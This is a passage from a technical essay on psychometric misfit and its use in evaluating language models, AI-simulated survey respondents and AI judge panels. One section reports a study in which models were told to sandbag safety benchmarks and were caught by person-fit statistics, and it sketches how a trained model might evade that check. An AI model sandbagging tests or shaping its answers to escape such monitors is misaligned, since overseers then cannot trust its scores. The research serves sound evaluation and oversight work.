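Published tests often do badly by either standard. Goretzko and colleagues reviewed 221 studies from the journal *Psychological Assessment* and took the best-fitting model from each paper. Under one common set of fixed cutoffs, 64.5% had an unacceptable fit. They could also calculate tailored cutoffs for 34 models, and by one method only about 14% of these fitted well according to CFI or RMSEA, and 33% according to SRMR. They attribute much of the misfit to the assumption that each question measures only one trait, which 91% of all the models in the review made. Some of the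 misfit may also be too small to matter, because tailored cutoffs become stricter as samples grow. Since most published tests fail these cutoffs, failing them is by itself weak evidence that a particular test has a serious flaw.

Psychologists can often accept a small amount of misfit. *Assessing the equivalence of Web-based and paper-and-pencil questionnaires* describes strictly one-dimensional tests as rare, and treats one dominant trait as good enough if the others have little effect on the answers. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants a usable score, but an overseer looking for an omitted factor needs a stricter one, because that factor may be one of the weaker traits.

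### Which questions have something extra in common?

A test maker who suspects an extra trait can compare the observed and predicted correlations for each pair of questions. In the mathematics test, the largest difference is 0.08, between the word problems, which are the questions that the extra trait affects.

A modification index estimates how much chi-square would fall if the model allowed one more connection. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes it as a test of whether two questions remain related after accounting for the hidden traits. With 500 children, allowing the parts specific to each of the two word problems to covary would reduce chi-square from about 41 to 8 on average. A fall of more than 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

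A small connection can be statistically significant in a large sample, so it is useful to estimate its size. Oberski and Vermunt (2018) provide such an estimate in *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment*, for models in which the hidden variable is group membership. They applied it to census data on Hispanic ethnicity and to medical experts' readings of X-rays.

Someone who keeps adding the connection with the highest modification index will eventually fit the model to chance patterns. Goretzko and colleagues therefore recommend checking any revised model on new data.

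For item response models, the most popular statistic for pairs of questions is Q3, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. For each person and question, the analyst subtracts the expected score, given the person's estimated ability, from the actual score. Q3 is the correlation between these differences, called residuals, on one question and those on another.

Even when local independence holds, the average Q3 is usually slightly negative, because the analyst estimates ability from the same answers used to compute Q3. In the simplest item response models, each person's residuals add up to roughly zero, so a positive residual on one question tends to go with negative ones on others. With n questions, Q3 therefore averages about −1/(n − 1).

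Researchers have used cutoffs for Q3 anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, often without giving a reason. To find better ones, Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, simulated tests with no local dependence. The tests had 10, 15 or 20 questions, 200 to 1,000 people, and two or four answer options, and were either well matched to people's ability or too easy for them. The researchers simulated 10,000 data sets for each of 204 combinations. The highest Q3 to expect by chance rose with the number of questions and fell with the number of people, so no single cutoff suited every test. The gap between the highest Q3 and the average was more stable. Christensen and colleagues suggest treating a pair of questions as dependent if its Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average, and say that a gap above 0.3 would be unlikely for independent questions.

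They also reanalysed teachers' ratings of hyperactivity and impulsivity in 566 Danish schoolchildren. The average Q3 for the nine questions was −0.12, close to the −1/8 that the formula gives. The highest, 0.34, was between "Blurts out answers" and "Difficulty awaiting turn". The highest Q3 exceeded 0.19 in just 5% of 10,000 simulations matched to this data set, so the dependence was almost certainly real. The corresponding 5% cutoff for the gap between the highest Q3 and the average was 0.26, above the suggested 0.2, so it is safer to run a simulation for each test than to rely on the rule.

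The simulations also show the value of choosing which pair of questions to test before seeing the data. A researcher who did so would have needed a Q3 of only about 0.06 for significance at the 5% level, compared with 0.19 for one who searched all 36 pairs for the highest value.

Using a fixed cutoff for Q3 without considering the average Q3 can hide a problem. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version*, a study of a ten-question checklist on nicotine dependence, found that the highest Q3 for any pair of questions was 0.196, just under its cutoff of 0.20, and concluded that local independence held. But the average Q3 for ten questions is probably around −0.11, which would put that pair about 0.3 above average. Under the rule that Christensen and colleagues suggest, the study should have flagged the pair.

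### Three explanations for one residual correlation

Suppose the test maker finds the extra correlation between the two word problems. Reading ability could explain it, but so could a phrase that both problems use, such as "at least", if some children misunderstand it. Or children might need the answer to one problem to solve the other.

As with the essay marks for accuracy and originality, a second factor can produce exactly the same correlations as a direct effect of one problem on the other. The second factor is unlabeled in the model, so it could be reading or the misunderstood phrase. The test maker can't tell from the size of the misfit which of the three explanations is right.

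*Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) reports a distinction that Wen-Hung Chen and David Thissen drew in 1997 between two kinds of dependence between test items. Underlying dependence comes from a latent variable missing from the model, while surface dependence doesn't. Christensen and colleagues give an example that requires no extra trait. People who can walk several miles can also walk one mile, so their answers to questions about the two distances are logically linked.

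Sabel and colleagues show that the ambiguity is general. They start with a model that has several traits, keep only the trait of interest, and average over the others. They then treat whatever the other traits contributed to several questions as direct dependence between those questions. The resulting one-trait model has exactly the same means and covariances as the original. They worked this out for tests that count things, such as how many ideas a person comes up with, and earlier researchers had done it for right-or-wrong answers. The two models can still differ in more complicated patterns, such as how often three particular answers occur together, but the usual pairwise statistics don't use those patterns.

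In practice, test makers read the questions to judge why they are linked. *Using item response theory to enrich and expand the PROMIS®*, a study of health questionnaires for children, used a statistic to find suspicious pairs of questions and then checked whether their content was similar. If it was, the researchers fitted a bifactor model with an extra factor for the pair. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* also examined the content of linked questions, in a questionnaire on living with breast cancer. The most strongly linked pair, with an adjusted Q3 of 0.703, asked about numbness at rest and numbness during activity. The reviewers judged the two questions to be clinically related but conceptually distinct, and so not redundant. Such judgments are sensible, but they may miss a shared cause that is not apparent from the wording.

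### Do the questions work the same way for everyone?

Comparing groups can help choose between explanations for misfit. Measurement invariance means a test relates to the hidden trait in the same way in every group. In a factor model, this requires every group to have the same factors, the same loadings, and the same expected mark on each question for people with equal ability. The groups may still differ in average ability.

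In item response theory, a question that violates this shows differential item functioning. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reading test with a passage on a subject that one sex knows more about. To model this, they add a term to the formula:

P(Xⱼ = 1 | θ, x) = exp(dⱼ + aⱼθ + γⱼx) / (1 + exp(dⱼ + aⱼθ + γⱼx))

where x is 1 for people in one group and 0 for people in the other. If γⱼ is zero, the question works the same way for both. If γⱼ is −1, a person in the first group has a 46% chance of answering correctly when an equally able person in the other has a 70% chance.

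The test maker could compare native speakers with children who have just started learning the test's language. If the word problems are harder for the learners than for native speakers of equal mathematical ability, language matters for those questions. That makes reading or wording a more likely explanation than a carried-over answer.

Chen and colleagues note, however, that the model can't fix the position of the ability scale in the two groups without a further assumption. If all six questions had a = 1 and γ = −1, the data would look exactly as if the learners had lower mathematical ability and the test were fair. The test maker therefore has to assume that at least some questions work the same way in both groups. The test maker must also have recorded each child's group, so this check depends on already having some idea of what the hidden cause might be.

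### One pupil's odd answers

Person-fit statistics look for individuals whose pattern of answers is improbable given their ability. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, lists several uses, including detecting fraud in exams and finding people who fill in surveys carelessly. One of the most popular statistics is l_z:

l_z = Σ(Xᵢ − Pᵢ)wᵢ / √(ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)wᵢ²), where wᵢ = log(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))

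Here Xᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Pᵢ is the person's probability of answering correctly. The numerator is the log probability of the person's whole pattern of answers, minus its expected value. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the result on a standard scale, where large negative values mean the answers are surprising.

Suppose a pupil has probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 of passing five questions. The table gives each question's contribution to the numerator if the pupil passes only the three easiest or only the three hardest.

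| Probability of passing | wᵢ | Passes the three easiest | Passes the three hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.944 | 0.147 | −2.797 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.220 | −1.978 |
| 0.7 | 0.847 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 0.4 | −0.405 | 0.162 | −0.243 |
| 0.2 | −1.386 | 0.277 | −1.109 |
| Total | | 1.06 | −5.87 |

The standard deviation is 1.159, so l_z is about +0.9 for the pupil who passes the three easiest questions and −5.1 for the one who passes the three hardest. Both have a total score of 3, so the total alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

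Adding up the probabilities of all the patterns at least this unlikely gives about 6 in 10,000. A normal curve would put the chance of a value below −5.1 at about one in five million, but l_z is only approximately normal, and the approximation is poor for a test this short. A probability of 6 in 10,000 is still suspicious for one pupil, but if a million children took the test, around 600 would produce such a pattern by chance.

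Another problem is that the analyst has to estimate each person's ability from the same answers. This makes l_z vary less than a standard normal variable, even on long tests, so the usual cutoffs miss too many odd patterns. Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay derives it more simply. The correction subtracts (ΣPᵢ′wᵢ)²/I from the variance, ΣPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)wᵢ², where Pᵢ′ is the rate at which Pᵢ rises with ability and I is the information the test provides about ability. If the five questions above differ only in difficulty, this lowers the standard deviation by just 2%. The correction is larger when nearly all the questions are easy for the person, or nearly all are hard.

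Person-fit statistics can reveal a hidden cause that affects too few people to show up in the correlations. Suppose one pupil in a hundred has seen the answers to the hard questions, while other pupils of the same ability pass each with probability 0.2. The leak produces a correlation of only about 0.04 between any two of these questions, but a cheat who also fails some easy ones could have a very low l_z. In the mathematics test, by contrast, reading ability changes the correlation between the two word problems across hundreds of children, but two questions are too few to make many individual children's answers look strange.

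## What does test misfit show about language models?

Researchers who give tests to language models can look for misfit in the answers, as psychologists do. The test-taker is usually either a whole model or an imaginary person whose answers a model makes up.

### Eight tests of safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response theory to eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 items in total. Each benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with rules for scoring the responses. Most test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but one tests whether it answers harmless requests that look harmful, and another tests whether it avoids stating falsehoods. The researchers collected responses from 192 models and fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave most models eight ability estimates. A high "ability" means only that the model tends to respond the way the benchmark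 rewards.

If safety were a single trait, one factor would account for the correlations among the eight abilities. For the 134 language models with a valid score on every item, one factor explained 47% of the variance, and the one-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.32, far above the usual cutoff of 0.06. With 134 cases and eight measurements, that RMSEA corresponds to a chi-square of roughly 290, whereas a correct model would average 20. Two factors explained 69% of the variance and three explained 77%. Only the three-factor model met the usual cutoff for CFI, at 0.97, and its RMSEA was still too high.

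The researchers named the three factors:

- **Refusal strictness** has three benchmarks of harmful requests at one end and the benchmark of harmless requests at the other. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.
- **Truthfulness** combines TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty, with Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
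- **Contextual harm** combines another benchmark of harmful requests with one about health. It correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

An average of the eight scores would hide the trade-off in refusal strictness, because a model could raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind.

The evidence for more than one factor is strong. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted models directly to the individual items, a single factor again did badly. But one criterion favoured two factors, and adding a third factor improved predictions for new models less than adding the second had. They therefore treat only "at least two" as a firm result, and describe the factor names as unvalidated summaries of the loadings.

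Another reason to be cautious about the names is that the factors could partly reflect how the benchmarks score answers. The four benchmarks in the first group all use a language model to score responses, the two behind contextual harm search responses for set phrases, and the two behind truthfulness use other kinds of automatic scorer. A model that words its refusals unusually might do badly on both benchmarks that search for phrases, however safe it is. Scoring all eight benchmarks in the same way would help to settle whether the scoring method affects the factors. Two of the factors also rest on only two benchmarks each, fewer than the three indicators that tetrad methods need.

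The pool of 192 models is small by the standards of human testing, and 36 of them come from one developer, Alibaba. To see how much this matters, the researchers split the models in half and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second. Adding assumptions that discouraged extreme estimates raised this to 68%, and the study bases its results on these more stable fits.

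### Spotting a model that changes its behaviour for a test

A model sandbags when it behaves differently on a test than it ordinarily would, so that its score is misleading. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues induced sandbagging by telling models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible. On a benchmark of harmful requests, this makes a model look safer than it normally is. The instruction applied to every item (uniform sandbagging), only to the kind of harm on which the model was weakest (targeted), or only to items containing a particular phrase (triggered).

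The researchers then calculated the person-fit statistic l_z from each model's answers to 196 items. They flagged a run if its l_z was lower than that of 90% of 171 models behaving normally, which set the false alarm rate at 10%. The resulting cutoff was −0.87. The cutoff from a standard normal curve, −1.28, would have missed more abnormal runs.

| Type of sandbagging | Runs flagged by person-fit | Typical rise in estimated ability |
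|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 (90%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Triggered | 29 of 30 (97%) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 (35%) | 1.69 |

Selective caution produces an odd pattern of results. For example, a model that suddenly refuses every request in its weakest category passes items that are hard for its estimated ability, while still failing easier ones elsewhere. Uniform caution usually produces results like those of a different, more cautious model. On an item with a discrimination of 1 that the model would otherwise pass half the time, a rise of 1.69 in ability increases the chance of passing to 84%, while a rise of 0.35 increases it only to 59%.

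An overseer with a record of the model's past behavior can look for this rise. The researchers re-estimated ability from 40 items, compared it with an earlier estimate, and caught 84% of the uniform runs. When they also used the person-fit test, they caught 94% to 97% of the runs of each type. But if a run is flagged whenever either test flags it, the false-alarm rate is at least the 10% of person-fit alone. The comparison also needs an honest earlier record, because a model that was equally cautious in the earlier test would show no change.

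These percentages come from only about 30 runs of each type. If the runs were independent, the true detection rate for targeted sandbagging could plausibly be from about 74% to 98%. The models were also following an instruction and had no reason to hide it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch, and that their experiments don't show that the tests would detect a model trained to evade them. Such a model could, for instance, become more cautious on easy items first, so that its pattern of answers would still look normal.

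The researchers also tried to detect when a company serves a different model under the same name, by comparing individual answers with saved ones. A 40-item ability test could not separate 41 of 8,911 pairs of models, but even those pairs typically disagreed on about a thousand items. One service's TruthfulQA results differed from its results two months earlier on 33.6% of items, against the 2% the researchers expected by chance. They conclude that its behaviour had changed, which may be right. But they also report that a service's results typically differ on 25% of TruthfulQA items when it is asked again, which makes 33.6% look less remarkable.

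### When the hidden factor is on record

Language models' scores on different capability tests, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, usually correlate strongly. Larger models, meaning those with more adjustable values, do better on nearly every test. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the common factor behind the scores is often just a stand-in for size rather than a measure of intelligence.

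Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with model size and have nothing else in common. They will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If they actually correlate at 0.75, the correlation among models of equal size is (0.75 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.31. A shared capability could explain this remaining correlation, but it is much weaker than the original 0.75.

Kearns builds this into a model in which size affects capabilities, and capabilities affect benchmark scores, which also contain some measurement error. On public leaderboard results, the model fitted better than an ordinary factor model on indices that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than a rival method that ignores measurement error. An overseer who finds a strong factor should therefore check whether it matches something already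 on record, such as a model's size, developer or release date, before concluding that nobody has measured it.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tested whether individual questions in these benchmarks have anything in common beyond the ability they are meant to measure. They calculated Q3, the correlation that remains between models' answers to two questions after accounting for ability. Across five benchmarks, each with about 3,500 to 4,700 models, the average Q3 was between 0.002 and 0.011. Depending on the benchmark, only 0.2% to 2.1% of pairs were more than 0.20 above the average, the threshold that Christensen and colleagues suggest for human tests. Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and attribute the exceptions to shared templates or topics.

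These low values are evidence against large clusters of linked questions, but weaker evidence against hidden factors in general. Before fitting the model, the researchers removed questions that correlated below 0.1 with the total score, along with those that nearly every language model got right. The first rule discards the questions that depend most on something other than the main ability. Thurstone criticized psychologists for similarly throwing out tests that disagreed. A factor such as model size, which raises scores on every question, would also mostly become part of the estimated ability and leave little trace in Q3.

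Chance is also unlikely to explain the pairs above the threshold. With 4,000 models, it typically moves a correlation by only about 0.016, so a gap of 0.20 almost certainly reflects a real link. An overseer looking for an omitted factor should start with those pairs.

### Language models answering as people

Some researchers use language models to simulate questionnaire respondents, which would be much cheaper than recruiting real ones. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) asked five models, all now superseded, to invent 1,000 students each and answer 44 questions about learning as those students. The questionnaire is meant to measure five traits, including interest in the subject and test anxiety, though some studies of real pupils found more support for four traits.

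Neither structure fitted the answers from any of the five models. CFI ranged from 0.71 to 0.83, below the researchers' minimum of 0.90, and RMSEA ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. This alone doesn't show that the models answer differently from people, because the study had no human sample for comparison, and Goretzko and colleagues found that most published human tests fail such cutoffs too.

The loadings are more informative. For the two models with the clearest structure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash, study strategies, self-regulation and interest merged into one factor. In Claude's answers, four questions about memorising, such as one on copying out notes, grouped with test anxiety instead. In the other three models' answers, questions with reversed wording, such as "It is hard for me to decide what the main ideas are", often did not group with the trait they belong to. The direction of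 the wording may have acted as a separate factor there.

A 2026 study did have a human sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, started with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. Each of 37 language models then answered as 100 of those employees, given details such as age, role and sector. The researchers compared factor loadings using Tucker's φ:

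φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² Σyᵢ²)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of question i in the two groups. It equals 1 when the loadings are proportional. But φ can also be high for uninteresting reasons. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a φ of 0.98 with the same numbers in the order 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, because all of them are large and positive. The researchers therefore shuffled the questions 500 times to see how high φ would be by chance.

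| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models better than chance, of those with a usable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 35 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 35 |

Work engagement has the highest average φ, but ten language models did no better on it than shuffled questions would. Confirmatory models did not converge reliably, so the researchers left them out of the scoring.

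The simulated employees' answers also distinguished less clearly between traits. Each questionnaire has several subscales, and 67% of the pairs of subscales were too similar to count as separate traits under a standard test, compared with 33% for the real employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model may form one overall impression of a person, such as "hardworking", and answer everything to match. If they are right, the misfit comes from an extra factor that is much stronger in the simulated employees than in the real ones.

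### Does the misfit mean anything?

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures are a reason to stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, a score means the same thing for people and models only if each question relates to the trait in the same way in both groups, a property called measurement invariance.

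Sühr and colleagues give the example of a question about whether one is inventive. Its loading on open-mindedness is 0.60 among 470 people, but only 0.25 when GPT-4 takes the test 100 times. Open-mindedness therefore explains about 36% of the variance in the human answers and 6% in GPT-4's. They say the question may mean something different to GPT-4, or GPT-4's answers may not depend on the same traits. They argue that in either case the question can't measure GPT-4's personality.

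However, the human cases in this comparison are different people, while the GPT-4 cases are runs of one model that differ only because it chooses its words partly at random. A trait that distinguishes people need not explain how one person's answers vary from day to day, so the loadings could differ even if GPT-4 imitated one person perfectly. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they list the choice of what counts as a case among the unsolved problems.

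Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, object to using factor fits to judge how well a model can simulate people, calling this "both trivial and irrelevant". Personality questionnaires often fail to show invariance between human populations, so they think it unreasonable to expect a simulation to pass. They want a measure that shows whether simulations are improving while they are still poor. They test whether average personality changes with age in a simulated population as it does among real people, and report a closer match when the model gets more detailed and realistic descriptions of the people it is imitating.

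Bai and colleagues are right that failing a test of invariance doesn't show that models differ from people more than people differ from one another. But the Lithuanian study largely avoids this objection, because it compares simulated employees with real ones from the same population. On an overall measure of similarity to the full human sample, the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89 and the best language model scored 0.81. A simple statistical model, fitted only to the other 163 employees, scored 0.82. Giving the language models a full profile of the employee raised their average score by 0.18 over giving them no profile, but adding a description of changes at the employee's workplace made almost no difference.

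The two positions also conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of a test. Someone who wants to say that a model is open-minded needs a good factor fit, because the fit is part of the evidence that the score measures open-mindedness. Checking whether simulations are improving doesn't require one. An overseer can also use misfit as a sign that the list of traits doesn't account for the answers. The sign is weak when human samples misfit just as badly, and stronger when they fit better, as they do for the blurred subscales.

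### A questionnaire built for language models

A test designed for AI might avoid these problems. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that vary between language models, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. Contreras found five factors, named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. They were nearly the same in both halves of the data (φ of at least 0.957) and stayed largely intact when Contreras removed one developer's models at a time.

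The five-factor model fit poorly by the usual indices. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.65 even when every question could load on every factor, and 0.53 under stricter rules. So a set of factors can be highly repeatable and still leave much of the pattern in the answers unexplained.

The more serious problem is that the answers hardly predict behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 of them for the same five traits. Averaged over the traits, the correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09. Unreliable ratings can't explain this, because a panel of AI judges agreed with the human raters much better, at 0.51. Guardedness is the clearest case, since people rated it more reliably than any other trait, but its correlation with the models' self-descriptions was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest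 correlation, at 0.40, although with so few models even that could be due to chance.

This limits what an overseer can learn from questionnaires, even ones that fit well. The factors describe differences in how models answer questions about themselves, but a model's decisions may depend on something else. The safety benchmarks have an advantage because they record what models do when they receive a request, though only under test conditions.

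For responsiveness, a one-trait model also constrains the correlations among the three sources of data. Suppose one trait explains the self-descriptions, human ratings and AI judges' ratings, with positive loadings s, h and j. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings is sh. The product of the other two correlations is sj × hj, or shj². Since j² can't be more than 1, sh must be at least as large as that product. Unlike a tetrad, this inequality needs only three measurements.

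The data appear inconsistent with a single trait. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings, which correlated at 0.59 with the human ratings. If one trait explained all three measures, the self-descriptions and human ratings should correlate at 0.31 or higher, but they correlated at only 0.18. This suggests that the self-descriptions and the AI judges' ratings share something that the human ratings don't. The shortfall remained after Contreras adjusted for the length and formatting of the responses. But with only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for its size includes zero, so a single trait remains possible.

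## Can disagreement among AI judges expose a bias they share?

Developers often average the scores of several AI judges, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. This works for mistakes that each judge makes separately, but if all the judges prefer long answers, averaging won't remove that preference.

Suppose each judge's score is the sum of the answer's quality, a preference for length that all the judges share, and noise specific to that judge, with variances of 1, 0.25 and 1. One judge's score then correlates with quality at 1/√2.25, or 0.67. Averaging ten judges divides the noise variance by ten and raises the correlation to 1/√1.35, or 0.86. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/√1.25, or 0.89, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared preference.

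### How many votes is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the correct answer to each was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

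n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. With the same correlation, even a very large panel would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such pairs. Disagreement can't reveal these 29 errors, because the judges all agreed. Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so the judges' reading may sometimes have been as good as that of the human majority. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

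More accurate judges can make more strongly correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons they judged, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adjusting for item difficulty barely changed the correlation among the stronger models, but Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well the small models did, which may not capture what is hard for the stronger ones.

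A panel can still be useful when it is equivalent to only two or three independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed each configuration alone. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, but identifying the best member requires knowing the correct answers.

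### Separating quality from bias

Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, tries to remove shared biases without an answer key. It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the entry for two judges is zero when their scores are unrelated once every other judge's score is fixed. A hidden variable that affects all the judges usually makes every entry nonzero, in a recognisable pattern.

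Suppose each of four judges gives a score that is the sum of quality and independent noise, each with a variance of 1. The covariance matrix of the scores has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, and its inverse has 0.8 on the diagonal and −0.2 everywhere else. The inverse equals the identity matrix minus a matrix in which every entry is 0.2. The identity matrix shows that no judge is directly linked to another. The second matrix has rank 1, which points to one hidden variable.

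In general, if K is the inverse covariance matrix of the judges (J) and the hidden variables (H) together, the inverse for the judges alone is

Θ = S − L, where S = K_JJ and L = K_JH K_HH⁻¹ K_HJ

S is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, if few judges are directly linked, as two versions of the same model might be. L has low rank if there are few hidden variables. (Trek separation uses the rank of a block of covariances in a similar way.)

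CARE has three steps:

1. Estimate Θ by inverting the covariance matrix of the actual scores.
2. Find the S and L that minimise ½‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ(‖S‖₁ + τ‖L‖\*). The first term measures how badly S − L fits. ‖S‖₁ is the total size of the entries of S, and penalising it removes weak links. ‖L‖\* is the sum of L's singular values, and penalising it removes weak hidden variables. The numbers γ and τ set the strength of the two penalties.
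3. Split L into separate factors, decide which one is quality, and weight the judges by their loadings on it.

This last step describes CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores.

### When the split is unique

Data can determine S and L separately only if each affects many judges. A preference that only two judges share looks the same as a direct link between them, as with the essay marks.

Even if L is known exactly, it doesn't determine the hidden variables, because two suitable blends of quality and length produce the same L as quality and length themselves. Zhao and colleagues prove that the hidden variables are unique, apart from their order and signs, if they also have no direct links to each other, differ in strength, and have orthogonal connections to the judges. For quality and length, orthogonality means that multiplying each judge's connection to quality by its connection to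 length and adding up the results gives zero.

Orthogonality rules out the case that should worry an overseer most, in which every judge responds to quality and prefers long answers. In that case, all the products are positive and can't add up to zero. Orthogonality requires either that some judges prefer short answers or that the judges who respond to length ignore quality. If all the judges respond equally to quality and are equally noisy, orthogonality implies that their length preferences already cancel in a plain average.

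Zhao and colleagues accept that real data rarely satisfy the condition, and prove that small departures from it cause only small errors. Larger departures can make CARE worse than averaging. Suppose four judges respond equally to quality, and two of them respond as strongly to length. Quality, length and each judge's noise all have variance 1. The average of the four scores correlates with quality at 0.82. The strongest factor in L blends quality with length, so it gives the two biased judges about 1.6 times the weight of the others, and the correlation falls to 0.78. The best weights would give the biased judges a third of the others' weight, for a correlation of 0.85.

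For such cases, Zhao and colleagues suggest subtracting the weaker factors from the strongest one, each in proportion to its strength. In this example, that raises the correlation to 0.84. But the sign of a factor is arbitrary, and if the analyst subtracts the second factor with the wrong sign, the correlation drops to 0.66.

A model that leaves out the bias altogether can also give misleading weights. If the analyst allows only one hidden variable, the distance between the estimated and true directions of quality (both scaled to length 1) is at most

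2‖E‖/δ

where ‖E‖ is the strength of the omitted factors in L and δ is the strength of quality. If the omitted factors are a tenth as strong as quality, the estimate can be off by at most about 11 degrees. If they are half as strong, it could be off by as much as 60 degrees, and beyond that the theorem gives no guarantee. These are worst cases. A weaker factor that is exactly orthogonal to quality does no harm.

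If every judge has the bias in proportion to its response to quality, L has only one factor and the bias is undetectable, as in the tetrad tests. CARE can therefore expose a shared preference only if some judges have more of it, relative to their response to quality, than others.

### Results on 12 benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues used panels of small open-weight models and compared the combined scores with people's ratings or other reference labels. In all six tasks where the judges gave numerical scores, CARE-SVD had the smallest average error, between 3% and 25% lower than that of the best rival method. The largest reported reduction, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting on one dataset, UltraFeedback. Plain averaging did much better than majority voting there, and CARE-SVD's error was only 9% lower than that of plain averaging.

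In the other six tasks, the judges identified toxic comments or chose the better or safer of two texts. Zhao and colleagues also tested a second version, CARE-Tensor, which treats quality and bias as yes-or-no variables. It uses S to sort the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them, and analyses the products of three scores, one from each group. These products can identify the hidden variables without the orthogonality condition. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions:

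| Task | Plain average | Best rival | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, preferred answer | 55.1 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | 69.0 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU, better answer | 72.6 | 73.4 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU, safer answer | 71.7 | 73.5 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SHP, preferred answer | 63.4 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize, preferred summary | 68.3 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

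CARE-Tensor beat the plain average every time, but CARE-SVD lost to it on three tasks. An overseer without an answer key couldn't tell which version to trust. CARE also relied partly on answer keys in these tests, because Zhao and colleagues used 15% of the labelled data to choose settings such as γ.

They also gave judges worthless answers, such as a lone semicolon, to see whether the judges would accept them as correct. Majority voting accepted 44% to 67% of these answers, depending on the type. CARE-Tensor rejected every answer of two types, including the semicolon, but accepted 37% to 50% of the other four types.

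Kohli argues that methods like CARE can't overcome the lack of independence between judges. In his tests, established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Another method, which used the correlations between errors, closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another. He didn't test CARE, whose results suggest that differences between judges can sometimes be useful. But he is right that no weighting can remove a bias that every judge has to the same degree.

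### Is the strongest factor quality?

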